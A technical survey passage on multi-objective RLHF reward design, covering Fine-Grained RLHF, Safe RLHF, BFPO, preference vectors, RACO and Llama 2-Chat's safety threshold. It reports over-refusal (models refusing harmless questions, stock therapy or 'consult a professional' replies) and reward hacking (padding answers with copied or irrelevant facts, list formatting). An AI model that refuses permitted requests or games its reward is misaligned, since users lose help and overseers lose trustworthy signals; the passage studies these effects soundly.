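Lowering only the relevance weight changed all three scores. The answers became longer and drew more heavily on the passages, a pattern Wu and colleagues found in 24 of the 30 examples they read. Factuality rose partly because it is scored by counting sentences. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked occurred where the policy answered the question directly, so adding background copied from the passages can raise the share of correct sentences without correcting the answer.

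Between the first and second policies, completeness rose by 0.370 and relevance fell by 0.124, a gain of 3.0 in completeness per unit of relevance lost. Between the second and third, the weight was cut by a larger proportion, but completeness rose by only 0.102 and relevance fell by 0.088, a gain of 1.2 per unit.

These ratios describe the trade-offs that this policy could learn to make with these reward models. They would be the same for every reader, even though someone who only wants a date might refuse both trades and a student writing an essay might accept both. We can use the ratios to infer preferences only when someone chooses between the policies. A person who looked at all three and picked the middle one would show that they value a unit of relevance as much as some amount between 1.2 and 3.0 points of completeness, provided that they traded at a constant rate and ignored factuality.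 Wu and colleagues used the middle setting as their default because it balanced the rewards. It also had the highest word overlap with human-written answers, though by only about one point out of 100.

The gain in completeness was also too small to offset the loss in relevance. With a relevance weight of 0.3 and 5.4 sub-sentences, losing 0.124 of relevance lowers the reward by about 0.4, while gaining 0.370 points of completeness raises it by 0.11. Something else must have increased the total reward for longer answers, most likely the factuality score, which adds 0.5 for every additional correct sentence.

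### Removing one score at a time

The ablations support this explanation. In these, Wu and colleagues trained the policy without one of the reward models and measured the results on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Reward models used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.69 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.76 |
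| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.92 |

Removing the factuality model lowered the completeness score far more than removing the completeness model did. It also shortened the answers by 24 tokens, compared with 8 when the completeness model was removed. The factuality reward encouraged the policy to copy passages, and copying made the answers more complete. A developer who raised only the completeness weight to get more complete answers would have overlooked the factuality reward, which had the larger effect.

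Without the relevance model, nothing in the combined reward discouraged extra sentences. The policy copied long stretches of the passages, sometimes repeating itself, and the average answer length rose to 179.31 tokens, close to the limit of 200. Without the factuality model, the policy tended to answer directly and often made things up.

Wu and colleagues also plotted the three rewards during training with all three reward models. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. They conclude that the reward models compete, since relevance favours leaving information out and completeness favours including it. They rescaled each curve to a common spread, so the plot shows when the scores changed direction but not how large the changes were. The table shows that relevance ended at 0.516, barely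 above its starting value of 0.514, so nearly all of its early gain was lost.

### The comparison with ordinary RLHF

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary RLHF, using a single reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences. Workers then compared the two policies' answers to 200 test questions. They rated the Fine-Grained RLHF answer better for 61 questions (30.5%) and worse for 49 (24.5%), with the other 45% tied. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than a quarter of the time. The difference in completeness was clearer, with the Fine-Grained RLHF answer rated better in 19.5% of cases and worse in 9.5%. Its answers also contained fewer relevance and factual errors.

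Even a decisive win would have revealed little about the effect of adding scores, because the two policies differed in the kind of feedback, the number of reward models and how often the scores arrived. The ordinary reward model was also weak, ranking only 57.2% of pairs correctly. The experiments show that a weighted sum can train a policy on three conflicting scores without any of them collapsing, and that changing a weight shifts the balance in a predictable direction. Wu and colleagues did not compare the sum with any other way of combining the same scores. They also used the same weights for every question, whether the answer was a single date or a long explanation, and did not ask readers which of the three policies they preferred.

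Other researchers soon reused the error labels and reward models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, combined each type of error label with the workers' overall preferences, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) still used the three reward models as a test bed. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, came closer to testing the sum itself. They compared adding the factuality score to a general quality score with adding it only when general quality is already high. The second design had higher averages on both scores. A language model acting as judge preferred its answers in 54% of decided comparisons, plus or minus 6 points over three training runs, so that preference could easily be noise. The second design also rescaled the factuality score, so the threshold may not explain all of the improvement, and the test left out relevance and completeness.

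More recent work somewhat weakens the case for scoring small pieces of text. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of rewarding the intermediate steps of a solution. Given equal training time, none beat a standard algorithm that gives every token of a solution the same credit.

The conflict between detail and relevance has outlasted the method. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on another fixed weighted sum:

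R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that a web search supports. Precision is now the share of claims that are supported, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before, so a long answer no longer adds a fixed amount of reward per sentence. But the old failure returned when Chen and colleagues left out the judge. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0, the model gave 38.3 supported facts per answer, up from 23.5 before training, and its precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5%. However, the judge used for evaluation preferred its answers to the starting model's only 36.9% of the time, because many of the added facts were true but irrelevant. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and then recited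 facts about immigration law. Setting μ to 0.1 raised the win rate to 51.8%. Chen and colleagues then chose λ = 0 for their main model, which won 54.4% of the time and still gave 29.0 supported facts per answer with no direct reward for detail.

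## Helpfulness against harmlessness: a fixed penalty or a limit on harm

The most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often also the most harmful one, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more directly than detail and relevance do. A developer can set a fixed penalty, which subtracts the same number of points for every point of harm, or a limit on the policy's average harm. Setting a limit doesn't require the developer to choose a fixed weight, but under ideal conditions it produces the same policy as a fixed penalty of the right size.

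### Evidence of the conflict

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other kind should be right about half the time, so these models must have learned to give higher scores to the responses that raters rejected in those comparisons.

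The conflict also led many of their early policies to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request. The workers had also picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data showed what to avoid but seldom showed a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so the mix of prompts can shift the balance just as a reward weight can.

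When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models lose less accuracy because they are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones and then score each kind by a different standard.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (June 2026), Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the networks. They trained six small base networks from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families separately on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 reward models. One of their tests uses pairs of responses to requests that a model should refuse, and to requests that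 it should answer even though they may look unsafe. The table shows how often each kind of reward model scored the right response higher.

| Training data | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Training on both kinds of data produced a workable compromise that was less accurate on each test than the better specialist.

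Tanwar and Atanasova then selected the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The sets from the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. In the models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that mattered for only one aim never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either single-aim group, which explains some but not all of the difference.

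To test whether the shared neurons worked the same way for both aims, they copied the neurons' activity from each specialist into the model trained on both. They scored each task +1 if the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones, so the two specialists used the shared neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is much weaker evidence of a conflict. The networks were also small, and the results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the conflict weakens as models get larger.

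### Safe RLHF

In Anthropic's data, workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had workers judge both qualities in the same responses. The workers first labelled each response safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, but only 62% when asked for a single overall preference.

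Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful responses. Extra terms in the cost model's loss use the safety labels to push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The labels also fix a constant that could otherwise be added to the cost of every response to a prompt without changing the comparisons. This matters because Safe RLHF averages costs over many prompts.

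The fixed-penalty baseline trains the policy on

R − ν·C

Dai and colleagues tried ν values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. Penalties of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and penalties of 5 or more did the reverse. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

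Safe RLHF replaces the penalty with a limit L:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ L

Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Under the cost model's formula, a response with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being judged less harmful than one on the border between safe and unsafe.

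To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty that changes during training:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·(average C − L)

λ rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, for example, λ rises to 1.08 if the average cost is two points above the limit and falls to 0.92 if it is two points below. Between updates to λ, the policy trains on the reward (R − λ·C) / (1 + λ), with a KL penalty. At any given step, this reward is an ordinary weighted sum, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness.

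After three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that workers labeled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. These gains come from the whole process, which included new comparisons in every round and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. Only the comparison with the seven fixed penalties tests the effect of the multiplier on its own.

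### Where the multiplier settles

Dai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio can overemphasise one objective, and that adjusting the multiplier λ avoids this. But λ stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, or when λ has shrunk almost to zero because the policy meets the limit without a penalty. After that, the policy trains on a fixed weighted sum.

The two methods also share the same optimum, because the best policy under a fixed penalty ν is also the best one under a limit equal to its average cost, c. If another policy had an average cost of c or less and earned more helpfulness reward after the KL penalty, it would also have a higher total under ν, so the first policy would not have been the best under that penalty.

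The reverse, that every limit matches some fixed penalty, holds under ideal conditions where training can reach any distribution over responses and at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. Blending two policies averages their helpfulness and their costs, and the blend's KL penalty is at most the average of theirs. The curve of best attainable reward against the limit is therefore concave, and its slope at each point gives the fixed penalty for which that point is the best result. Because the KL penalty makes the best policy unique, the limit and that fixed penalty produce the same policy.

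In the borderline request from the section on trade-offs, the full answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of 2, the partial answer has 0.7 and 0.1, and the refusal has −1 and −2, where cost is the negative of the safety score. This example assumes that the starting model gives each response a third of the time and that β = 1. With a limit of 0 on the average cost, the multiplier rises to 1.01, and the best policy gives the full answer 37% of the time, the partial answer 25% and the refusal 38%. A fixed penalty of 1.01 gives the same percentages. Tightening the limit to −1 raises the multiplier to 1.38 and cuts full answers to 15%.

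The developer sets a limit on harm instead of a penalty weight, so nobody has to guess how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth, although choosing a limit implies an answer. Training finds the weight, called the multiplier, automatically in one run instead of seven, and searches for it again when new data change the scores. If every cost score doubled, the multiplier would halve under a limit of zero and the policy would stay the same, whereas harm would count twice as heavily under a fixed penalty. With a limit of −3, the developer would also have to double the limit to keep the policy the same.

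The search is most useful when the KL penalty is weak. With no KL penalty, the best policy in the example switches from always answering in full to always refusing as the fixed penalty on harm rises past 1. Under a harm limit of 0, the best policy is an even mixture of the two. With a fixed penalty of exactly 1, that mixture is also optimal, but so is every other mixture.

Real training seldom reaches the optimum, so a multiplier that changes during training can still lead to a different policy than a fixed one. That may be why Safe RLHF beat the fixed penalties, but the best penalty may also have been between the values that Dai and colleagues tried. The KL penalty may have differed too. Safe RLHF divides its total by 1 + λ, but R − ν·C has no such division, so a large ν makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. A closer test would train again from the start, using the multiplier's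 final value as a fixed penalty with the same scaling.

### What an average allows

A limit on average harm lets many safe responses offset a few dangerous ones. Nineteen responses with a cost of −3.5 and one with a cost of 6 average −3.0, which meets the limit from the later rounds of Safe RLHF. The policy can also offset a harmful answer by making answers that are already safe even safer. These answers can be on different topics, since one multiplier covers every prompt.

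A limit on the cost of each response can select a compromise that no fixed penalty selects. In the example, if no response may have a cost above 0.1, the policy can choose only the partial answer or the refusal, and the partial answer is more helpful. If the limit applies only to the average cost, the most helpful policy without a KL penalty never gives the partial answer. It answers in full 52.5% of the time and refuses the rest of the time. Dai and colleagues first wanted a limit on each response, but they used a limit on the average, which cannot select such a compromise.

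A model's average cost can be low even when many of its responses are harmful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to another base model, a version of Mistral-7B. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness, measured as the negative of the cost, barely changed, from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and further training did little to target harmlessness. The final average cost of −1.83 was well below zero, yet about 32% of the responses were still harmful.

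Li and colleagues proposed a method that rescales each objective's gradient, the direction in which that objective would move the policy's parameters, and then looks for a direction that improves both objectives. The method scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, and 16% of its responses were harmful. They also compared a version that accepts weights from the user with fixed weighted sums. This version generally did better at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, while the fixed sums did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8, where one objective clearly dominates. In those cases there is less conflict to manage, and a plain sum pursues the dominant objective directly.

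### Making helpfulness depend on safety

Another approach drops the constant trade-off rate. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), multiply the two qualities:

reward = (safety + average safety) × (helpfulness + ½)

Safety and helpfulness are probabilities, and the average is over the policy's responses to the same prompt. If that average is 0.5, raising helpfulness from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the reward of a safe response but only 0.5 to that of an unsafe one. Llama 2-Chat and GPT-5, which the next section covers, also make the value of helpfulness depend on safety.

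BFPO never computes this reward during training. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each pair of responses gets a label that sets how strongly training should favour the more helpful one:

label = 1.5 (if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 (if the less helpful one is safe) − 0.5

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Label |
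|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

The middle rows violate preferential independence because training favours the more helpful of two safe responses but the less helpful of two unsafe ones. This matches the developer's preference for the muddled poison recipe over the clear one.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, and safety by the share of the model's responses that were harmless when prompts were designed to provoke harmful responses.

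| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 10.83 | 64.9% |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.2% |

BFPO was nearly as safe as the policy trained only on safety data and three times as helpful. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that policy relied on a public reward model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's scores did not separate good responses from bad ones clearly enough. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss like BFPO's, is a better baseline, and it came close to BFPO without using the new labels. BFPO's lead in safety also depended on other choices. When Zhang and colleagues removed the final −0.5 from the label and stopped drawing equal amounts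 of safety and helpfulness data, the share of harmless responses fell to 88.8%, slightly below IPO's, while helpfulness rose to 15.59.

### Combining the aims after training

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, waited until after training to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They used DPO to train helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful copies of a model. The unhelpful and harmful copies learned from the same comparisons as the helpful and harmless ones, but with the labels swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful copy's parameters from the helpful copy's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and subtracting the harmful copy's from the harmless copy's gives one for harmlessness. A developer multiplies each vector by a chosen number and adds both to the starting model. Like reward weights, these numbers set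 a balance, but they scale changes to the parameters, so their ratio is not a trade-off rate between scores.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, BFPO and Reward Soup, which interpolates model parameters. Human judges ranked the four methods' responses. In a separate test, the researchers counted how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless factual questions.

| Method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
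|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 38.4% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% | 10.1% |

Preference vectors did much better on helpfulness and only slightly worse on harmlessness. Much of the difference in refusals may come from the training algorithm, since the two methods that refused most both used reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, refusals on the same Llama model rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. BFPO did poorly on harmlessness here but well in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the data and the test.

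The method still leaves trade-offs, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. On a smaller Llama model, adding two more vectors, for honesty and emotionally supportive replies, lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. All four qualities were still better than in the starting model.

### Changing the route to a weighted optimum

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (RACO), tested a fixed weighted loss more directly. Their baseline adds a DPO loss from helpfulness comparisons to one from harmlessness comparisons, with fixed weights. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the two sets of labels disagree about a pair, the combined loss for that pair is lowest when the model's implied chance of preferring the response favored by the 0.8-weighted labels is 80%. Adding two rewards instead creates no such stopping point, so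 only the KL penalty limits the change.

A training step on the weighted loss can still make the less important objective worse. Suppose the policy has only two parameters, the gradients of the two losses are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. RACO adds a correction that favours the objective making the least progress. If the correction is 40% as long as the weighted gradient, the direction becomes (0.57, 0.46), and a small step against it lowers both losses. RACO also caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight, so that a minor objective cannot dominate the correction.

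As with the Lagrange multiplier, training with RACO still ends at a stationary point of a fixed weighted sum. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever RACO converges, the gradient of the fixed weighted loss is zero. The correction is always shorter than the weighted gradient and so can't cancel it, which means training can stop only where the weighted gradient is zero. However, a language model's loss can have many such points, and the path training takes may determine which one it reaches.

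The route seemed to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, the fixed weighted loss and AMoPO, a method that adapts its weights during training, generally improved the more heavily weighted quality but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

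The results for safety were less consistent. Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models and had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of the same two baselines, prioritizing harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, its lowest win rate was 43%. Every reported percentage corresponds to a whole or half number out of 83, which suggests a test of 83 prompts. With so few prompts, a win rate from about 39% to 61% could be due to chance.

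Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, question whether training should settle the conflict. In their example, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², is highest at 0, and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², is highest at 1. The policy that maximizes their equally weighted sum always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each. If the system instead draws two responses and keeps the one that scores higher on whichever reward the user cares about, always answering 0.5 leaves nothing to choose between. The best policy then spreads its responses evenly across the range from 0 to 1, and the kept response earns 0.83 on average.

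## Combining scores without a constant trade-off rate

When helpfulness and safety have fixed weights, an extra point of safety adds the same amount to the total at every level, so no choice of weights can make the partial answer to the borderline request score highest. A developer who wants that answer can keep the same reward models and change the formula that combines them. Researchers at Google reshaped each score before adding the scores together. For its chat model Llama 2-Chat, Meta ignored helpfulness whenever a response looked unsafe. OpenAI multiplied helpfulness by safety when it trained GPT-5.

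The table applies these rules to the same three responses. The full answer scores 3 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, the partial answer 0.7 and −0.1, and the refusal −1 and 2. The threshold and product rules need scores between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid converts each score first in those rows.

| Rule | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
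| Sum of log-sigmoids | −2.18 | −1.15 | −1.44 |
| Sum with utility-inspired safety score | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Threshold, ordinary prompt | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Threshold, prompt tagged as risky | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Except on tagged prompts, all of the new rules rank the partial answer first. They differ in how they treat gambles and very unsafe responses, and in how much a small error in a score can matter.

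### Good on every count

Wang and colleagues derived their formula from a goal. They wanted the policy to write what the starting model would write if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying the original probability of each response by the chance that the response is good. An exponent sets the strength of the change:

target policy ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

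The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀ by exp(reward/β). The two expressions are the same if the reward is log P(good).

Comparisons do not show whether a response is good in any absolute sense, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of that, and the reward becomes

log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

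where r_ref is the score of the reference response. Subtracting it removes any constant that the reward model adds for the prompt, which would otherwise affect which part of the curve a response falls on.

An extra point of score adds about 0.95 to the reward three points below the reference, about 0.5 at the reference, and only about 0.05 three points above it. The reward never exceeds zero. For the two responses that beat a good reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the tenfold shift in their relative odds shrinks to a factor of 1.01.

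For several rewards, the goal is a response that is good on every count. If the judgements are independent, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is a sum:

R = log sigmoid(h − h_ref) + log sigmoid(s − s_ref)

Here h and s are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities with one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Both responses have the same total raw score. The first has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities and the second has a 45% chance, so with β = 1 the transformed reward favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

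The argument assumes that, for a given prompt and response, knowing that a rater found the response helpful does not change the chance that the same rater finds it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still conflict across responses. The assumption can fail when raters interpret a request differently. A model might give clear instructions when asked how to open a locked car. A rater who imagines an owner without keys may find them helpful and harmless, while a rater who imagines a thief may find them neither. If 60% of raters call the response helpful and 60% call it harmless, the formula gives a 36% chance that a rater calls it both. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and two separately trained reward models cannot narrow that range.

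The trade-off rate now depends on the response. When helpfulness is two points above its reference and harmlessness is two points below, a point of harmlessness is worth 7.4 points of helpfulness. When these positions are reversed, it is worth 0.14. For a response whose scores equal both references, no gain in helpfulness can make up for losing more than 1.1 points of harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights and use the references to set priorities. With a low helpfulness reference, a response counts as helpful enough sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. In the borderline example, raising the harmlessness reference by one point makes the refusal the best response. A developer still has to make a value judgement, but it is easier to choose an acceptable response than a trade-off rate between two scores without a shared unit.

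The transformed scores are still added together, so the two-gamble test gives the same result as before. Suppose each response has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of being good on each of two qualities. One policy gives responses that are strong on both qualities half the time and weak on both the other half. Another always gives responses that are strong on one and weak on the other. The first has a 41% chance of giving a response that is good on both qualities, and the second has a 9% chance. Both have an average reward of −2.41, because training averages the logarithms of the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. The reward can therefore be read as "good on every quality" when ranking single responses, but its average does not measure how often a policy gives such responses.

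### How the transformed sum performed

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's comparisons, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, which they did not train against, scored it above the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. For the baseline, they tried weighted sums of the raw scores with nine helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result.

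In one experiment, Wang and colleagues changed no parameters. They drew up to 191 responses to each prompt from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Responses selected by the transformed sum won more often than those selected by the best weighted sum. They attribute this gain mainly to requiring both qualities at once, because the selected responses stay close to what the starting model normally writes, which leaves little room for exploiting a reward model's errors.

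They also trained policies with PPO under KL penalties of different strengths. The transformed sum did better than the weighted sum at every distance from the starting model, and the gap was widest at large distances, where the weighted sum's results got worse. Policies trained with the transformed sum also more often produced responses with two similar scores, while those trained with the weighted sum tended to produce responses with one high score and one much lower.

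The measure of success suits the method, since a win requires the balance that the transformed sum aims for. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might rank the policies differently. Some of the improvement also does not come from combining scores, because the transformation again beat the raw score when Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone. It reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists to seem helpful and telling users to consult a professional to seem harmless.

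The reference score has to fit the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference responses. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained another model to predict a chosen percentile of the scores. They used the 85th percentile for helpfulness alone and the 75th when training on both qualities, and they think better settings probably exist.

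### A curve from economics

Maura-Rivero and colleagues start from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions that economists make about how utility depends on consumption. More bread is always better, but each piece adds less than the one before. An extra piece is worth almost nothing to a person with unlimited bread and an enormous amount to a person with none. In the version that they chose for their main experiment, the transformed score is

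log(1 + r − τ) if r is above τ, and p · (r − τ) otherwise

where τ is the threshold for an acceptable score and p is a penalty factor. A search on validation data led them to τ = 0 and p = 2. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score to it.

Below the threshold, a point of harmlessness is therefore worth two points of helpfulness. At a harmlessness score of 2, it is worth a third of a point. The formula has the diminishing returns of the Inada conditions, but the value of a point of harmlessness does not rise without limit as responses become more harmful, because the penalty grows only in proportion to the harm. Because the helpfulness score has no upper limit, enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. Under the log-sigmoid sum, once a response is helpful enough, further helpfulness can offset only a limited amount of harm.

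Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed scores. They had a larger Gemma model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two scores. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the model trained on transformed scores won 75% of the rest. It therefore won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the gain in harmlessness came with no measurable loss of helpfulness.

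Two variants help to locate the source of the gain.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty below the threshold, logarithm above | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| Double penalty only | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 7% | 82% |

Win rates are measured against the plain sum and exclude ties. Removing the logarithm shifted the balance modestly toward helpfulness. Removing the double penalty made the model so evasive that it almost never won on helpfulness. The trade-off rates do not explain this, because the logarithm alone never rewards harmlessness more steeply than the plain sum does. Something in the training process probably contributed, such as a shortcut the policy happened to learn.

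Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their tuned transformation with an equally weighted sum, but not with a sum that gave harmlessness a larger weight. Doubling the penalty below the threshold accounts for much of the transformation's effect, and a fixed weight of 2 would double it too. Wang and colleagues did search over weights for their baseline. The equally weighted sum also produced a weak model for comparison. Asked about hot dog toppings, the model offered pleasantries and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. Any rule that avoided such reward hacking would have won many comparisons against it.

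### Llama 2-Chat's threshold

Meta's rule for Llama 2-Chat (2023) is older and cruder. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected that a single network would have difficulty scoring both accurately. The table shows how often each model ranked pairs of responses correctly on Meta's own test comparisons. The last two columns include only pairs in which raters marked one response as significantly better.

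| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Each of Meta's two models was more accurate than the other on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was nearly as accurate as the safety model on safety comparisons. Anthropic's specialized models, by contrast, had done much worse than chance on each other's data. Meta's developers mixed safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data, and made helpfulness comparisons about a tenth of the safety model's data. The helpfulness score therefore reflected some of what raters thought about safety, so using it alone was less risky than its name suggests.

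Both scores run from 0 to 1. For reinforcement learning, the developers combined them as follows:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Before applying the KL penalty, the developers converted the result back to an unbounded scale and standardised it. Neither step changes the order of the rewards.

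On a tagged prompt, no amount of helpfulness makes up for any loss of safety. A curt refusal and a careful, useful answer earn the same reward if they are equally safe. On other prompts, only helpfulness affects the reward once the safety score is above the threshold. The developer has to choose the threshold and decide which prompts to tag, but doesn't have to set a trade-off rate.

The rule makes the reward discontinuous. For an ordinary prompt and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.95, the reward is 0.149 if the safety score is 0.149, but 0.95 if the safety score is 0.151. An error of 0.002 in the safety model's score can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages the response. Under the other formulas, an error this small cannot have so large an effect.

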